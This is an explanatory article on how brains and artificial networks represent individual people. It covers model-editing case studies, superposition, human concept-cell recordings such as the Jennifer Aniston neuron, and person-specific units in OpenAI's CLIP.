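# How neural networks represent individual people, and whether those representations can be edited

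## What it means for a network to represent one person

Brains and artificial neural networks both hold information about particular people. Someone who follows the news can recognize Barack Obama from a photograph, a cartoon or his printed name, and can say who he married. A large AI model can do much the same. Neuroscientists have asked since the 1960s what form this knowledge takes in the brain, and in particular whether single cells represent single people. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, now ask the same about artificial networks. Because they can read and overwrite every number in a network, they can also test whether it is possible to change or remove what the network holds about one person without changing the rest.

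### One person in one model

A model that takes both text and images might complete "Barack Obama is married to" with "Michelle" and "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii", and match his photograph to his name. All three pieces of knowledge depend on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use. The weights include no separate entry for Obama, and each piece of knowledge may depend on different weights. His photograph and his name may both activate one internal pattern that stands for Obama, which the model uses to retrieve his birthplace and his wife's name. Alternatively, the model may process his face along a separate route that never joins the one for his name.

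The difference matters to anyone who wants to change one part, for instance to make the model name a different spouse. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) attempt this in a small case study in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. The model should give the new name in response to four differently worded prompts for Obama's wife, while its answers to six others, about his birthplace, party, presidency, daughters, vice president and a book he wrote, should stay the same. Because all ten prompts are about Obama, they could not detect damage to what the model knows about anyone else, and none tests a fact that follows from the marriage, such as who his mother-in-law is.

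### Units, layers and features

A typical layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a function that sets negative values to zero or close to it. Each position in the resulting list is a unit, or artificial neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. Activations change with each word or picture, while the weights stay the same. A layer with $d$ units produces $d$ activations for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space.

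Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. This running vector at each token position is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of blocks, each of which reads it and adds something to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, so that the vector at "Obama" can also carry something of "Barack". The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the vector after block $\ell$ is

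$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

so the last vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks wrote along the way.

The "neurons" of a language model are the hidden units of these MLP layers. Yona and colleagues describe each one as a pair of vectors, where $w$ detects a pattern in the residual stream and $v$ writes an output back to it. In the simplest design, the unit's activation is $a = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and the unit adds $a$ times $v$ to the stream. A unit for Obama, if there were one, would have a $w$ that matches the vector at the end of his name and a $v$ that pushes the stream toward what later blocks need to answer questions about him. Qwen2.5-7B, the open language model that Yona and colleagues studied most closely, has 28 blocks with nearly 19,000 units in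 each, so there are over half a million candidates.

Knowledge about a person may also be spread across units. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something recognizable, and its strength is the dot product of the activations with that direction. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the presence of the thing it stands for, and that changing the feature change what the model does. A unit is the special case of a direction along one coordinate axis. In an MLP layer there is some reason to study those axes, because $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately. No operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream, so an "Obama direction" there could involve thousands of them. To find such directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations as the sum of a few directions from a large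 set.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

The effect of deleting a unit depends heavily on how many units represent each person. Suppose a very small network has to distinguish four people. It could use a local code, which gives each person their own unit, or a distributed code, which represents each person as a combination of positive and negative values on the same two units. The table shows both codes before and after deleting unit 1, which means fixing its activation at zero.

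| Person | One unit each | Unit 1 deleted | Two shared units | Unit 1 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Aniston | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Merkel | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Messi | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The deletion removes only Obama when each person has a separate unit, but when the four share units, it damages all of their representations by giving Obama the same code as Merkel and Aniston the same code as Messi. Deleting unit 2 instead only changes which people are confused with each other. A more careful editor might leave the units alone and cancel the part of the activations that lies along Obama's direction, (1, 1). This spares Aniston and Merkel, whose codes are at right angles to his, but it also removes Messi, whose code points in the opposite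 direction.

In a sparse code, which lies in between, a few units out of many represent each person. With four units and two per person, Obama might be (1, 1, 0, 0), Aniston (0, 1, 1, 0), Merkel (0, 0, 1, 1) and Messi (1, 0, 0, 1). Deleting unit 1 leaves Obama with (0, 1, 0, 0), which matches Aniston's code as well as Obama's. It leaves Messi with (0, 0, 0, 1), which matches Merkel's code as well as Messi's. The codes for Aniston and Merkel don't change. In a network with thousands of units, two people's sets of units would usually overlap far less.

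Local codes are easy to edit but use units inefficiently, since every new person needs a new unit. Twenty units that are either on or off can form more than a million patterns, but a local code can represent only twenty people with them.

### The grandmother cell

The popular name for a local code for people, "grandmother cells", comes from a joke. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students about a fictional neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she appears. The surgeon removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, who then remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. The surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, retells the story and points out that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed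 something similar in 1967, which he called "gnostic" neurons. Kubska and Kamiński (2021), in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, write that Konorski's cells coded categories of object, while Lettvin's responded to somebody familiar. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, complains that later writers blended the two ideas, and that nobody settled whether a grandmother cell was for one's own grandmother or for grandmothers generally.

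Definitions differ on how many cells represent one person. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* mentions an extreme version in which only one neuron responds to one concept. Gross's definition allows many cells for the same grandmother, all with the same responses, so losing one or two might do no harm. In the opposite view, as he describes it, each cell responds to a feature such as wrinkles or white hair, or to several different old women, and only the pattern across the group identifies a particular woman.

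### Why units might be shared

Many units in artificial networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. If Obama's name activates a unit like that, switching the unit off may make the model worse at handling dates.

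One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units by letting features share units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in very small networks, including one trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The shared code in the table is the four-feature arrangement rotated by 45 degrees.

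The same table shows why rarity matters. The shared code can be read by taking the dot product of the current activations with each person's code and setting negative results to zero. If the input is about Obama, he scores 2 and everyone else scores 0, which is correct. But if Obama and Messi appear together, their codes add to (0, 0) and neither can be detected. The same happens with Aniston and Merkel. Elhage and colleagues call such collisions interference, and they do little harm to a network if they are rare. People seem well suited to a shared code, since a given page mentions only a handful of the thousands in a model's training data.

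Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, calculated the limits of superposition in a simplified model where each feature is either present or absent. If a network with $d$ units represents $n$ features as evenly spread, nearly perpendicular directions, it can identify with high probability which features are present, as long as the expected number present is at most on the order of $d / \log n$. The total $n$ can be far larger than $d$.

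None of this proves that large language models work this way. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough units to represent each feature separately. The general case against looking at single units has also weakened. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that units with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since found that MLP units are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as the features from sparse autoencoders, though this doesn't show that any unit is dedicated to one person.

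### Four claims about a unit

Someone who reports an "Obama unit" may be making any of these claims:

1. The unit responds to Obama.
2. It responds to Obama and to no one else.
3. The model needs the unit in order to answer questions about Obama.
4. Activating the unit is enough to make the model answer as if the question were about Obama.

Recording activations can show that a unit responds to a stimulus. To tell whether it responds to the person or to the spelling of a name, researchers can test its invariance, which means whether it responds the same way to a photograph, a drawing, a full name or an alias. Selectivity, which means responding to one person and not to others, is harder to establish because researchers can test only a limited number of other people. Gosline reported in *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell* (2005) that a neuron in one patient fired for both Aniston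 and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, which researchers would have missed if they hadn't included Kudrow among the pictures.

Researchers test whether a model depends on a unit by ablation, which means switching the unit off or scaling its activation and seeing what the model can no longer do. Ablating a perfectly selective unit can have no effect if the network has other copies of it, as it would with Gross's grandmother cells. Switching off a unit that helps the model process any surname would also ruin its answers about Obama, so the experiment needs to include a second person about whom the model should still answer correctly.

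In injection, the reverse procedure, researchers set a unit to a chosen activation on an input that does not mention the person, and see what information the model gains. Yona and colleagues put the letter X where Obama's name would be, set the one unit they had matched to him, and asked for the spouse of X. A network may need a unit to identify someone even though that unit alone is not enough. In the table's shared code, the network needs unit 1 to tell Obama from Merkel, but unit 1 by itself gives (1, 0), which fits Obama and Aniston equally well. Even a successful injection does not show where the facts are stored. The unit may work like an index entry, directing later blocks to information stored elsewhere in the model. Yona and colleagues interpret their results roughly this way and call the units access points.

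### Three tests of a change

An edit to what a model has stored about Obama should be localized, reliable and free of side effects. It can meet any one of these criteria while failing the other two.

A change is localized if it affects a small, identifiable part of the network and the knowledge in question depends on that part. But Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm by intervention that it matters, and still be unable to control the behavior reliably, for instance because other parts of the network contribute to the same answer.

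An edit is more reliable when it holds across more ways of asking the question. If the model names the new spouse after "Barack Obama is married to" but still names Michelle when the question is in French or asks about "the 44th president", the edit has changed the response to one sentence and left most of the knowledge in place. The standard for removal is stricter, because a single wording that brings back the old answer shows that the information is still there.

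Side effects are the hardest to define. If an edit gives Barack Obama a new wife, his birthplace should stay the same, as should Merkel's and the model's general ability to write and reason. But his mother-in-law should presumably change too, so a model that still names the old one has changed too little. Removing a whole person is harder still, because some of the information a model stores about Michelle Obama or Joe Biden is also about Barack Obama. The patient in Lettvin's story similarly remembered his father after the operation but went blank when asked whom his father had married.

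## Recordings from single neurons in the human brain

Neuroscientists have found neurons in some patients that respond to photographs of one celebrity, and sometimes to that celebrity's name, while barely responding to the other people shown in the experiment. These neurons are the best-known evidence that a brain can represent a person with a small fraction of its cells.

### Recording from patients

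Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons may consider removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings can't locate that tissue, surgeons implant thin probes deep in the brain and wait for seizures, which can take a few days to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record from single neurons during the wait. A bundle of very fine wires runs through each hollow probe and sticks out a few millimeters beyond its tip. Eight of the wires pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons, and a ninth serves as a reference. Doctors choose the probe locations on medical grounds alone. Many are in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and which people need to form new memories of facts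 and events.

Each wire picks up spikes from several neurons at once. Software separates the spikes by shape, a step called spike sorting. In one 16-minute recording, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes on a single wire, and only 4% of them came from a neuron that responded to Vladimir Putin. The response was hard to see before sorting. Where the software can't tell neighboring neurons apart, researchers keep the combined signal and call it a multi-unit. Papers usually include multi-units in their counts of neurons, so the totals only approximate the number of cells.

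Researchers next have to find out what a neuron responds to, with perhaps half an hour of the patient's time. In a first screening session, the patient sees about 100 pictures on a laptop, each shown six times for one second in shuffled order, and presses a key to indicate whether the picture contains a person. The researchers choose celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives that the patient knows well, because neurons in this region respond more often to personally relevant pictures. Within a few hours, before the recording conditions change, they run further tests based on the pictures that produced a response.

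### Testing for invariance

A neuron that fires when a patient sees one photograph of Jennifer Aniston could be responding to her hair or to the brightness of the image. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) therefore followed up their screening by showing patients three to eight different pictures of each person or object that had produced a response. They counted a response as significant if, between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the neuron fired at least two spikes and its activity exceeded its average before the picture by more than five standard deviations.

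They then measured how well the neuron's spikes separated one person's pictures from other pictures. For any threshold, the hit rate is the share of Aniston's pictures that produce more spikes than the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of other pictures that do. Plotting the hit rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of Aniston produces more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of something else, counting ties as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

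To rule out chance, they computed the same area for 99 sets of randomly chosen pictures and called the neuron invariant only if the area for Aniston was larger than all 99. A neuron that responded strongly to only one of seven photographs would probably fail this test. If it responded to the other six no differently from the rest of the pictures, its area would be about $(1 + 6 \times 0.5)/7 \approx 0.57$, and many random sets would have an area at least that large.

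A neuron can meet this fairly generous definition while also responding to someone else. Among the neurons that met it, the area ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. At 0.76, a random picture of something else produces the stronger response about a quarter of the time.

### The Aniston and Berry cells

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 neurons, counting multi-units, from eight patients. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures it was tested with. Fifty-one passed the invariance test: 38 for a person, six for a building, five for an animal and two for a food.

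The most famous of the 51 was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired about five spikes in the first moments of its response to each of seven photographs of Aniston alone, and almost none at other times. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. Its area was 1.00, a perfect separation, only because the researchers grouped those pictures with the pictures of other people.

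A neuron in another patient's right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the written words "Halle Berry". It also fired for pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, whom she had recently played in a film, but not for other people in the role. Scientific American's *Searching for the Jennifer Aniston Neuron* adds that the costume hid her face. A masked woman and a written name share no visual features, so this neuron must have responded to something more abstract than appearance.

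A third patient accidentally provided a test of the same point by mistaking the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. One multi-unit responded to pictures of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", so its activity matched what the patient believed the pictures showed.

Responses to names were rare in this first study. The researchers tested names in 18 of their 21 sessions. Eight neurons, 6% of those that responded to anything, fired for a person or object and for the matching name but no other name.

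### From pictures to spoken names

Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009) added sound in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. They presented each person or object in three pictures, as a written name and as a name spoken by a computer. A neuron in one patient's hippocampus responded to all five versions of the television host Oprah Winfrey. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, which adjoins the hippocampus, responded to all five versions of Saddam Hussein and to nothing else in the experiment. Neurons that respond to different pictures of one person, place or thing, and to its written or spoken name, are now called concept cells.

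Some neurons must have acquired their responses quickly. According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, five of the more than 750 neurons in the study responded to one or more of the researchers, whom the patients had only just met. The researchers concluded that such a response can form within a day or two.

The most recent counts come from Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,415 neurons in 17 patients who learned a short story built around pictures that had already produced responses. Of the 339 neurons that responded to at least one picture, 314 responded to exactly one, and 86 of those also responded to the written name. The proportion varied a good deal by region:

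| Region | Responded to exactly one picture | Also responded to its written name |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 93 | 40 (43%) |
| Hippocampus | 98 | 31 (32%) |
| Parahippocampal cortex | 123 | 15 (12%) |

So most neurons that respond to exactly one picture don't qualify as concept cells, at least when the test is a written name. Responding to exactly one picture is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because each story used at most 12 pictures. The share of name responses was higher than in 2005, which may reflect the different selection of pictures and neurons as much as the brain itself.

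In the hippocampus and amygdala, these concept cells also fired when patients recalled the story, in the seconds before the relevant picture reappeared. An earlier experiment by Cerf and colleagues, which Roy (2013) describes in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, used the same effect. Patients saw two overlaid images, such as Aniston and the actor James Brolin, and tried to make one clearer by thinking about it, while a computer adjusted the blend based on the firing of four of their neurons. They succeeded in 596 of 864 attempts. Thinking of a person is evidently enough to activate a neuron that responds to that person's picture.

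### Why the discoverers reject the grandmother cell

Quian Quiroga and colleagues rejected the label "grandmother cells" for these neurons in 2005. Eight of their 51 invariant neurons responded to two different people or objects, and they had tested only a tiny portion of the things that a neuron might respond to. If each neuron responded to just one thing, they would have been very lucky to include it among 90 or so pictures, so the ease with which they found responses suggested that each neuron responded to several.

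When a neuron does respond to a second person, that person is often connected with the first. The usual example is the neuron that fired for both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, and the Oprah Winfrey neuron fired more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) describe a neuron that responded to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name and to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. A neuron for the category "*Rocky* actors" should have responded to Stallone too. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think the patient had formed a more specific association between Mr. T and Lundgren. In *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018) likewise found that when a neuron responded to several things, those things were usually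 associated.

Roy argues that these neurons are still grandmother cells. He takes the essence of the idea to be that a single cell can represent a complex concept however it is presented, and he counts categories such as "animals" or "faces" as concepts. A neuron that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow of *Friends* would then be a grandmother cell for a broader concept. This argument is hard to refute, but it makes the claim much weaker, because almost any group of associated people can count as a concept. Anyone trying to erase one person would still need to know how many other things the neuron responds to, because removing this one to erase Aniston would also affect the representation of Kudrow.

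### How many neurons, and how many concepts

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated the sparseness of neural responses from 1,425 neurons in 11 patients. They defined sparseness, $a$, as the fraction of all the things a person can recognize that make a given neuron respond. If a person can recognize $U$ things, a grandmother cell responds to only one of them, so $a = 1/U$. In a fully distributed code, each neuron responds to half of them, so $a = 1/2$.

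Suppose a neuron sees $S$ pictures and responds to $s$ of them. If every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\, a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

with a mean of $(s+1)/(S+2)$. A neuron that responds to one picture in 100 therefore suggests a sparseness of about 2%, and one that responds to none still suggests about 1%, because 100 pictures are too few to rule out a response to something else. To get a tighter estimate, Waydo and colleagues combined the neurons recorded together in each session. They used the number of neurons that responded to at least one picture and the number of pictures that made at least one neuron respond, and then averaged the resulting distributions over 34 sessions.

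The average distribution had a mean of 0.54% and a peak at 0.23%. With a looser definition of a response, three standard deviations above the neuron's usual activity instead of five, the mean rose to 1.2%. The rest is multiplication. The medial temporal lobes of both hemispheres contain about a billion neurons, so the number that respond to a typical concept is

$$10^9 \times 0.0054 \approx 5 \text{ million}$$

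and if an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object, each neuron responds to between $10{,}000 \times 0.0054 = 54$ and $30{,}000 \times 0.0054 = 162$ of them, which the paper rounds to 50–150.

Given these numbers, a neuron that responds to a hundred concepts will usually look dedicated to one, because most of the other 99 or so don't appear in the session. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a neuron that responds to at least one of 88 pictures responds to only 1.3 of them on average.

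The researchers treat this rough estimate as an upper bound. They showed patients familiar things, which produce more responses than unfamiliar ones, and they missed neurons that never fired. By one count, a common type of hippocampal electrode is close enough to 120 to 140 neurons to detect them, yet researchers typically identify one to five. If all the others were silent for everything, the number of neurons per concept would fall from millions to between about 40,000 and 225,000. The number of concepts per *active* neuron wouldn't change, so the active neurons still wouldn't be grandmother cells.

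The estimate could also be too low. The model assumes that every neuron is equally sparse, and it predicts that about 16 neurons should respond in a typical session. On average only eight did, though they responded to nearly as many pictures as predicted. This would be expected if some neurons respond to many things and others to nothing that a patient might see in a picture. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive neurons, the mean rose to 0.9%. They also concede that the neurons may indicate how recent or familiar a thing is, rather than what it is. Each neuron might then respond to only one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things that the patient's memory is currently tracking, but millions of neurons would still respond to each thing.

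This is a sparse code like the four-unit example, but with far more neurons. If the sets of neurons for different concepts are independent, Lettvin's imaginary surgeon could remove all five million neurons for one person and take away only about 0.54% of the neurons for any other person. But associated people share more neurons than chance would predict, so the surgeon would do the most damage to the patient's representations of the person's friends, family and co-stars.

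### Does the response depend on the context?

Researchers disagree about how much these neurons convey besides a person's identity. In rodents, many hippocampal neurons change their responses when the animal enters a new environment or starts a new task, which would help keep memories of different occasions separate. If human neurons did the same, one set of cells might respond to Aniston in a café and another to Aniston on television.

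Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested whether context changes how neurons respond to a person. They recorded from nine patients. For each session they chose two people, such as the actor Jackie Chan and the Argentine television host Diego Topa, and wrote two short stories about each. In one, the narrator ran into Chan at the Iguazú waterfalls at Christmas. The patients learned the stories and then told them from memory 10 to 15 times. Of 737 neurons, 33 distinguished between the two people (or, in five cases, between two places). Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about the same person, and none did during recall. A decoder that used all the neurons in a session identified the person in a story about 84% of the time, but identified the story itself only 46% of the time, compared with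 50% for guessing.

Because a small experiment can miss a real difference, Rey and colleagues also tested whether the responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent. They were in at least 95% of cases. However, the stories were brief and artificial, and every patient learned them in a hospital, so the contexts may have differed less than those of two real meetings.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, did find neurons that respond to context in the same part of the brain, but most were not the ones that respond to content. Sixteen patients read a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?", and then compared two pictures to answer it. Of 3,109 neurons, 597 responded differently depending on the picture and 200 depending on the question. Only 73 did both. Fifty neurons responded to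 a particular combination of picture and question. One, for example, responded to a picture of a train when the question was which image was brighter. Fifty is a small share of the neurons recorded, but chance would have produced only about three.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. "Context" meant the setting of a story in one experiment and the patient's current task in the other. Both groups found that most neurons that respond to a person or thing do so regardless of context, but they differed on the exceptions. Bausch and colleagues found that 21% of picture-sensitive neurons in the hippocampus were also sensitive to the question, compared with 7% of the other neurons there, so at least some human hippocampal neurons are sensitive to context.

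The task can even make a concept cell respond to a picture of something else. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) identified 61 concept cells, including one for a tie, in an earlier version of the experiment (*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*). The tie cell did not normally respond to a strawberry, but it did when the patient had just seen the tie and had to compare the two. This response came about 400 milliseconds later than the response to the tie, and 33 of the 61 cells behaved this way. The patient was most likely thinking of the tie again. A researcher who recorded only the response to the strawberry could easily have concluded that the cell represented both objects.

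### A person or a kind of face?

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic challenge in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*. They recorded 3,581 neurons from 19 patients across four experiments, and argue that many neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to a kind of face rather than to a particular person. If so, two people can activate the same neuron because they look alike, whether or not the patient associates them with each other.

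In the main experiment, 12 patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. Of the 1,577 neurons that fired often enough to analyze, 155 responded more strongly to some celebrities than to others, 53 of them to one person and 102 to several. To see whether the celebrities that each of these 102 neurons responded to looked alike, Cao and colleagues ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognize faces. They compressed its activations into a two-dimensional map on which similar faces lie close together. For each neuron, they marked every face with the neuron's firing rate, smoothed the result, and compared it with 1,000 versions made from shuffled responses. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people who made the neuron respond fell within one region of the map. These regions also predicted how neurons would respond to new faces, and the neurons responded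 equally to familiar and unfamiliar people within a region.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the patients saw each photograph only once, that the threshold for a response was just two standard deviations, and that the regions have odd shapes, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. The neurons that responded to one person did so after 438 milliseconds on average, which they consider too late for perceiving features and more consistent with memory. Quian Quiroga has a stake in the matter as lead author of the 2005 study, but the objection about the threshold is fair. The first test that Cao and colleagues applied passes one neuron in 20 by chance, or about 79 of 1,577. Their second test, which required a response to some celebrity well above the neuron's average, would not remove many of those, because the strongest of 50 random responses usually passes it. A substantial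 share of the 155 could therefore be false positives. But noise alone wouldn't explain why the regions predict responses to new faces.

Visual similarity and association are also hard to separate, because people who know each other are often of similar age or background, and casting directors may prefer a certain look. Aniston and Kudrow, for example, are co-stars and both blonde women. Cao and colleagues compared the celebrities' visual similarity with ratings of how closely people associated them. Of the neurons that responded to several people, 16 followed only similarity, 6 only association, 21 both and 19 neither.

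Visual similarity can't explain every response, since Mr. T looks nothing like Dolph Lundgren and no face map explains a response to a spoken name. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, conclude from responses to pictures and names that neurons in this region mostly don't encode sensory detail, which they attribute to the neocortex, the outer layers of the brain. Cao and colleagues propose that their neurons are an intermediate step between facial features and particular people, so both kinds of neuron could exist. Their main experiment used only photographs, so it doesn't show whether a neuron that responded to the ten pictures of one celebrity would also have responded to the celebrity's name.

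### What the recordings leave open

All of these studies record from a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. Cao and colleagues recorded 3,581 neurons, but that is fewer than 200 per patient, out of about a billion in the region. Every patient had severe epilepsy, and doctors placed the wires where they needed to look for seizures. A typical session includes about 100 pictures, mostly of famous people or the patient's own family, so we learn little about how the brain represents a neighbor or someone met once. As Niediek and colleagues point out, any neuron that seemed unresponsive might have proved to be a concept cell if they had shown the right picture.

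None of these experiments switched a neuron off, so nobody knows how losing the Aniston cell would affect a patient. If the estimate of millions of neurons per concept is even roughly right, losing one would make no noticeable difference. Even losing all of them might not erase what the patient knows about Aniston. Arruda and Quian Quiroga regard concept cells as pointers to details stored in the neocortex, an idea close to the "access points" that Yona and colleagues propose for language models.

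The closest thing to a test is the case of H.M., an epilepsy patient whose surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. He could no longer form new memories and lost some recent ones, but he performed about as well as other people on tests of general knowledge. This suggests that much of a person's knowledge can survive the loss of the region where concept cells are found. The evidence is indirect because nobody had recorded from his neurons beforehand and the operation removed far more than the cells that respond to any one person.

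## Units that respond to particular people in vision models

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network while it processes millions of pictures, which neuroscientists cannot do with a patient's brain. In 2021 a team at OpenAI did this with CLIP, a model the company had trained to match images with captions, and found units that each respond to one public figure in photographs, drawings and writing. But most of the people CLIP can recognize have no unit of their own. At least one network trained only to recognize faces spreads every identity over many units.

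### Person units in CLIP

CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet, adjusting the weights so that each picture's vector was more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. Any information about who was in a picture came from its caption.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a late layer of the image network in four versions of CLIP, mainly one with about 2,560 units in that layer. For each unit, they looked at which pictures in a large dataset and which English words, printed as images, activated it most. They also used feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image to increase one unit's activation. In a sample of 50 units, they judged 76% to have a clear meaning and 18%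 to be polysemantic, and could not interpret the other 6%.

The first unit of this kind that OpenAI's researchers noticed responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and the printed word "spider". OpenAI compared it to the Halle Berry neuron in its announcement. The unit is similarly invariant but much less selective, since it also responds to real spiders and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man stories.

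Some real people have units too. One unit responds to Barack Obama and more weakly to Michelle Obama. Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every version of CLIP. They think who gets a unit depends partly on chance, how often the person appears in the data, and how strongly people react to that person. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton unit.

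OpenAI found no unit specifically for Jennifer Aniston in CLIP, but it did find one for *Friends* that responds to her. CLIP represents most people this way, through a combination of units that often stand for related subjects. The Trump unit, for instance, helps represent his vice president, Mike Pence, so deleting it would probably damage CLIP's representation of Pence too. Other knowledge is harder to trace to units. CLIP can often recognize that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but OpenAI found neither a San Francisco unit nor a sensible combination such as "California" plus "city".

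### What a unit's strongest pictures can show

Looking at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly is a good way to find candidates, but it reveals little about the unit's weaker responses. Goh and colleagues therefore divided the Trump unit's full range of activations, from most negative to most positive, into equal intervals and took a fixed number of pictures from each. Someone then sorted the roughly 650 pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit.

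More than 90% of the pictures that activated the unit by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Besides his face, the unit responds to caricatures and effigies of him and to "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags push its activation below zero.

This test measures precision, the share of strong responses that are about Trump, but not recall, the share of Trump pictures that produce a strong response. Suppose 1,000 of a million pictures show Trump, and the unit responds very strongly to 100 of them and not at all to the other 900. Nearly every picture at the top of the scale would still show him. The 900 misses would lie near zero among almost a million unrelated pictures, and a sample of 50 from that interval would probably include none of them.

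To get around this, Goh and colleagues also started from the people. They searched the web for pictures of Trump and ten other public figures speaking at a microphone, and compared the unit's typical response to each. The strength of the response roughly matched how closely people associate each figure with Trump. They describe such a unit as responding to a range of associations, and most strongly to the person.

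A unit's weaker responses can even have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Another unit in CLIP responds most strongly to the flags and names of East African countries, but its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly reflect the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who had seen only the pictures that activate this unit most strongly would not expect deleting it to affect how CLIP represents faces.

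Goh and colleagues tested some emotion units by injecting activation into them while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the matching emotion word went up. But their evidence about the Trump unit comes only from its activations, which don't show whether CLIP needs the unit.

### Why a written label can override the picture

A unit that responds to both a thing and its name leaves later steps unable to tell which of the two was in the picture. When CLIP classifies an image, it scores each candidate caption $c$ approximately as

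$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_i a_i\, w_i(c)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_i(c)$ is the weight that the caption gives to that unit. The sum depends on how active a unit is, whatever made it active. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, so printing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

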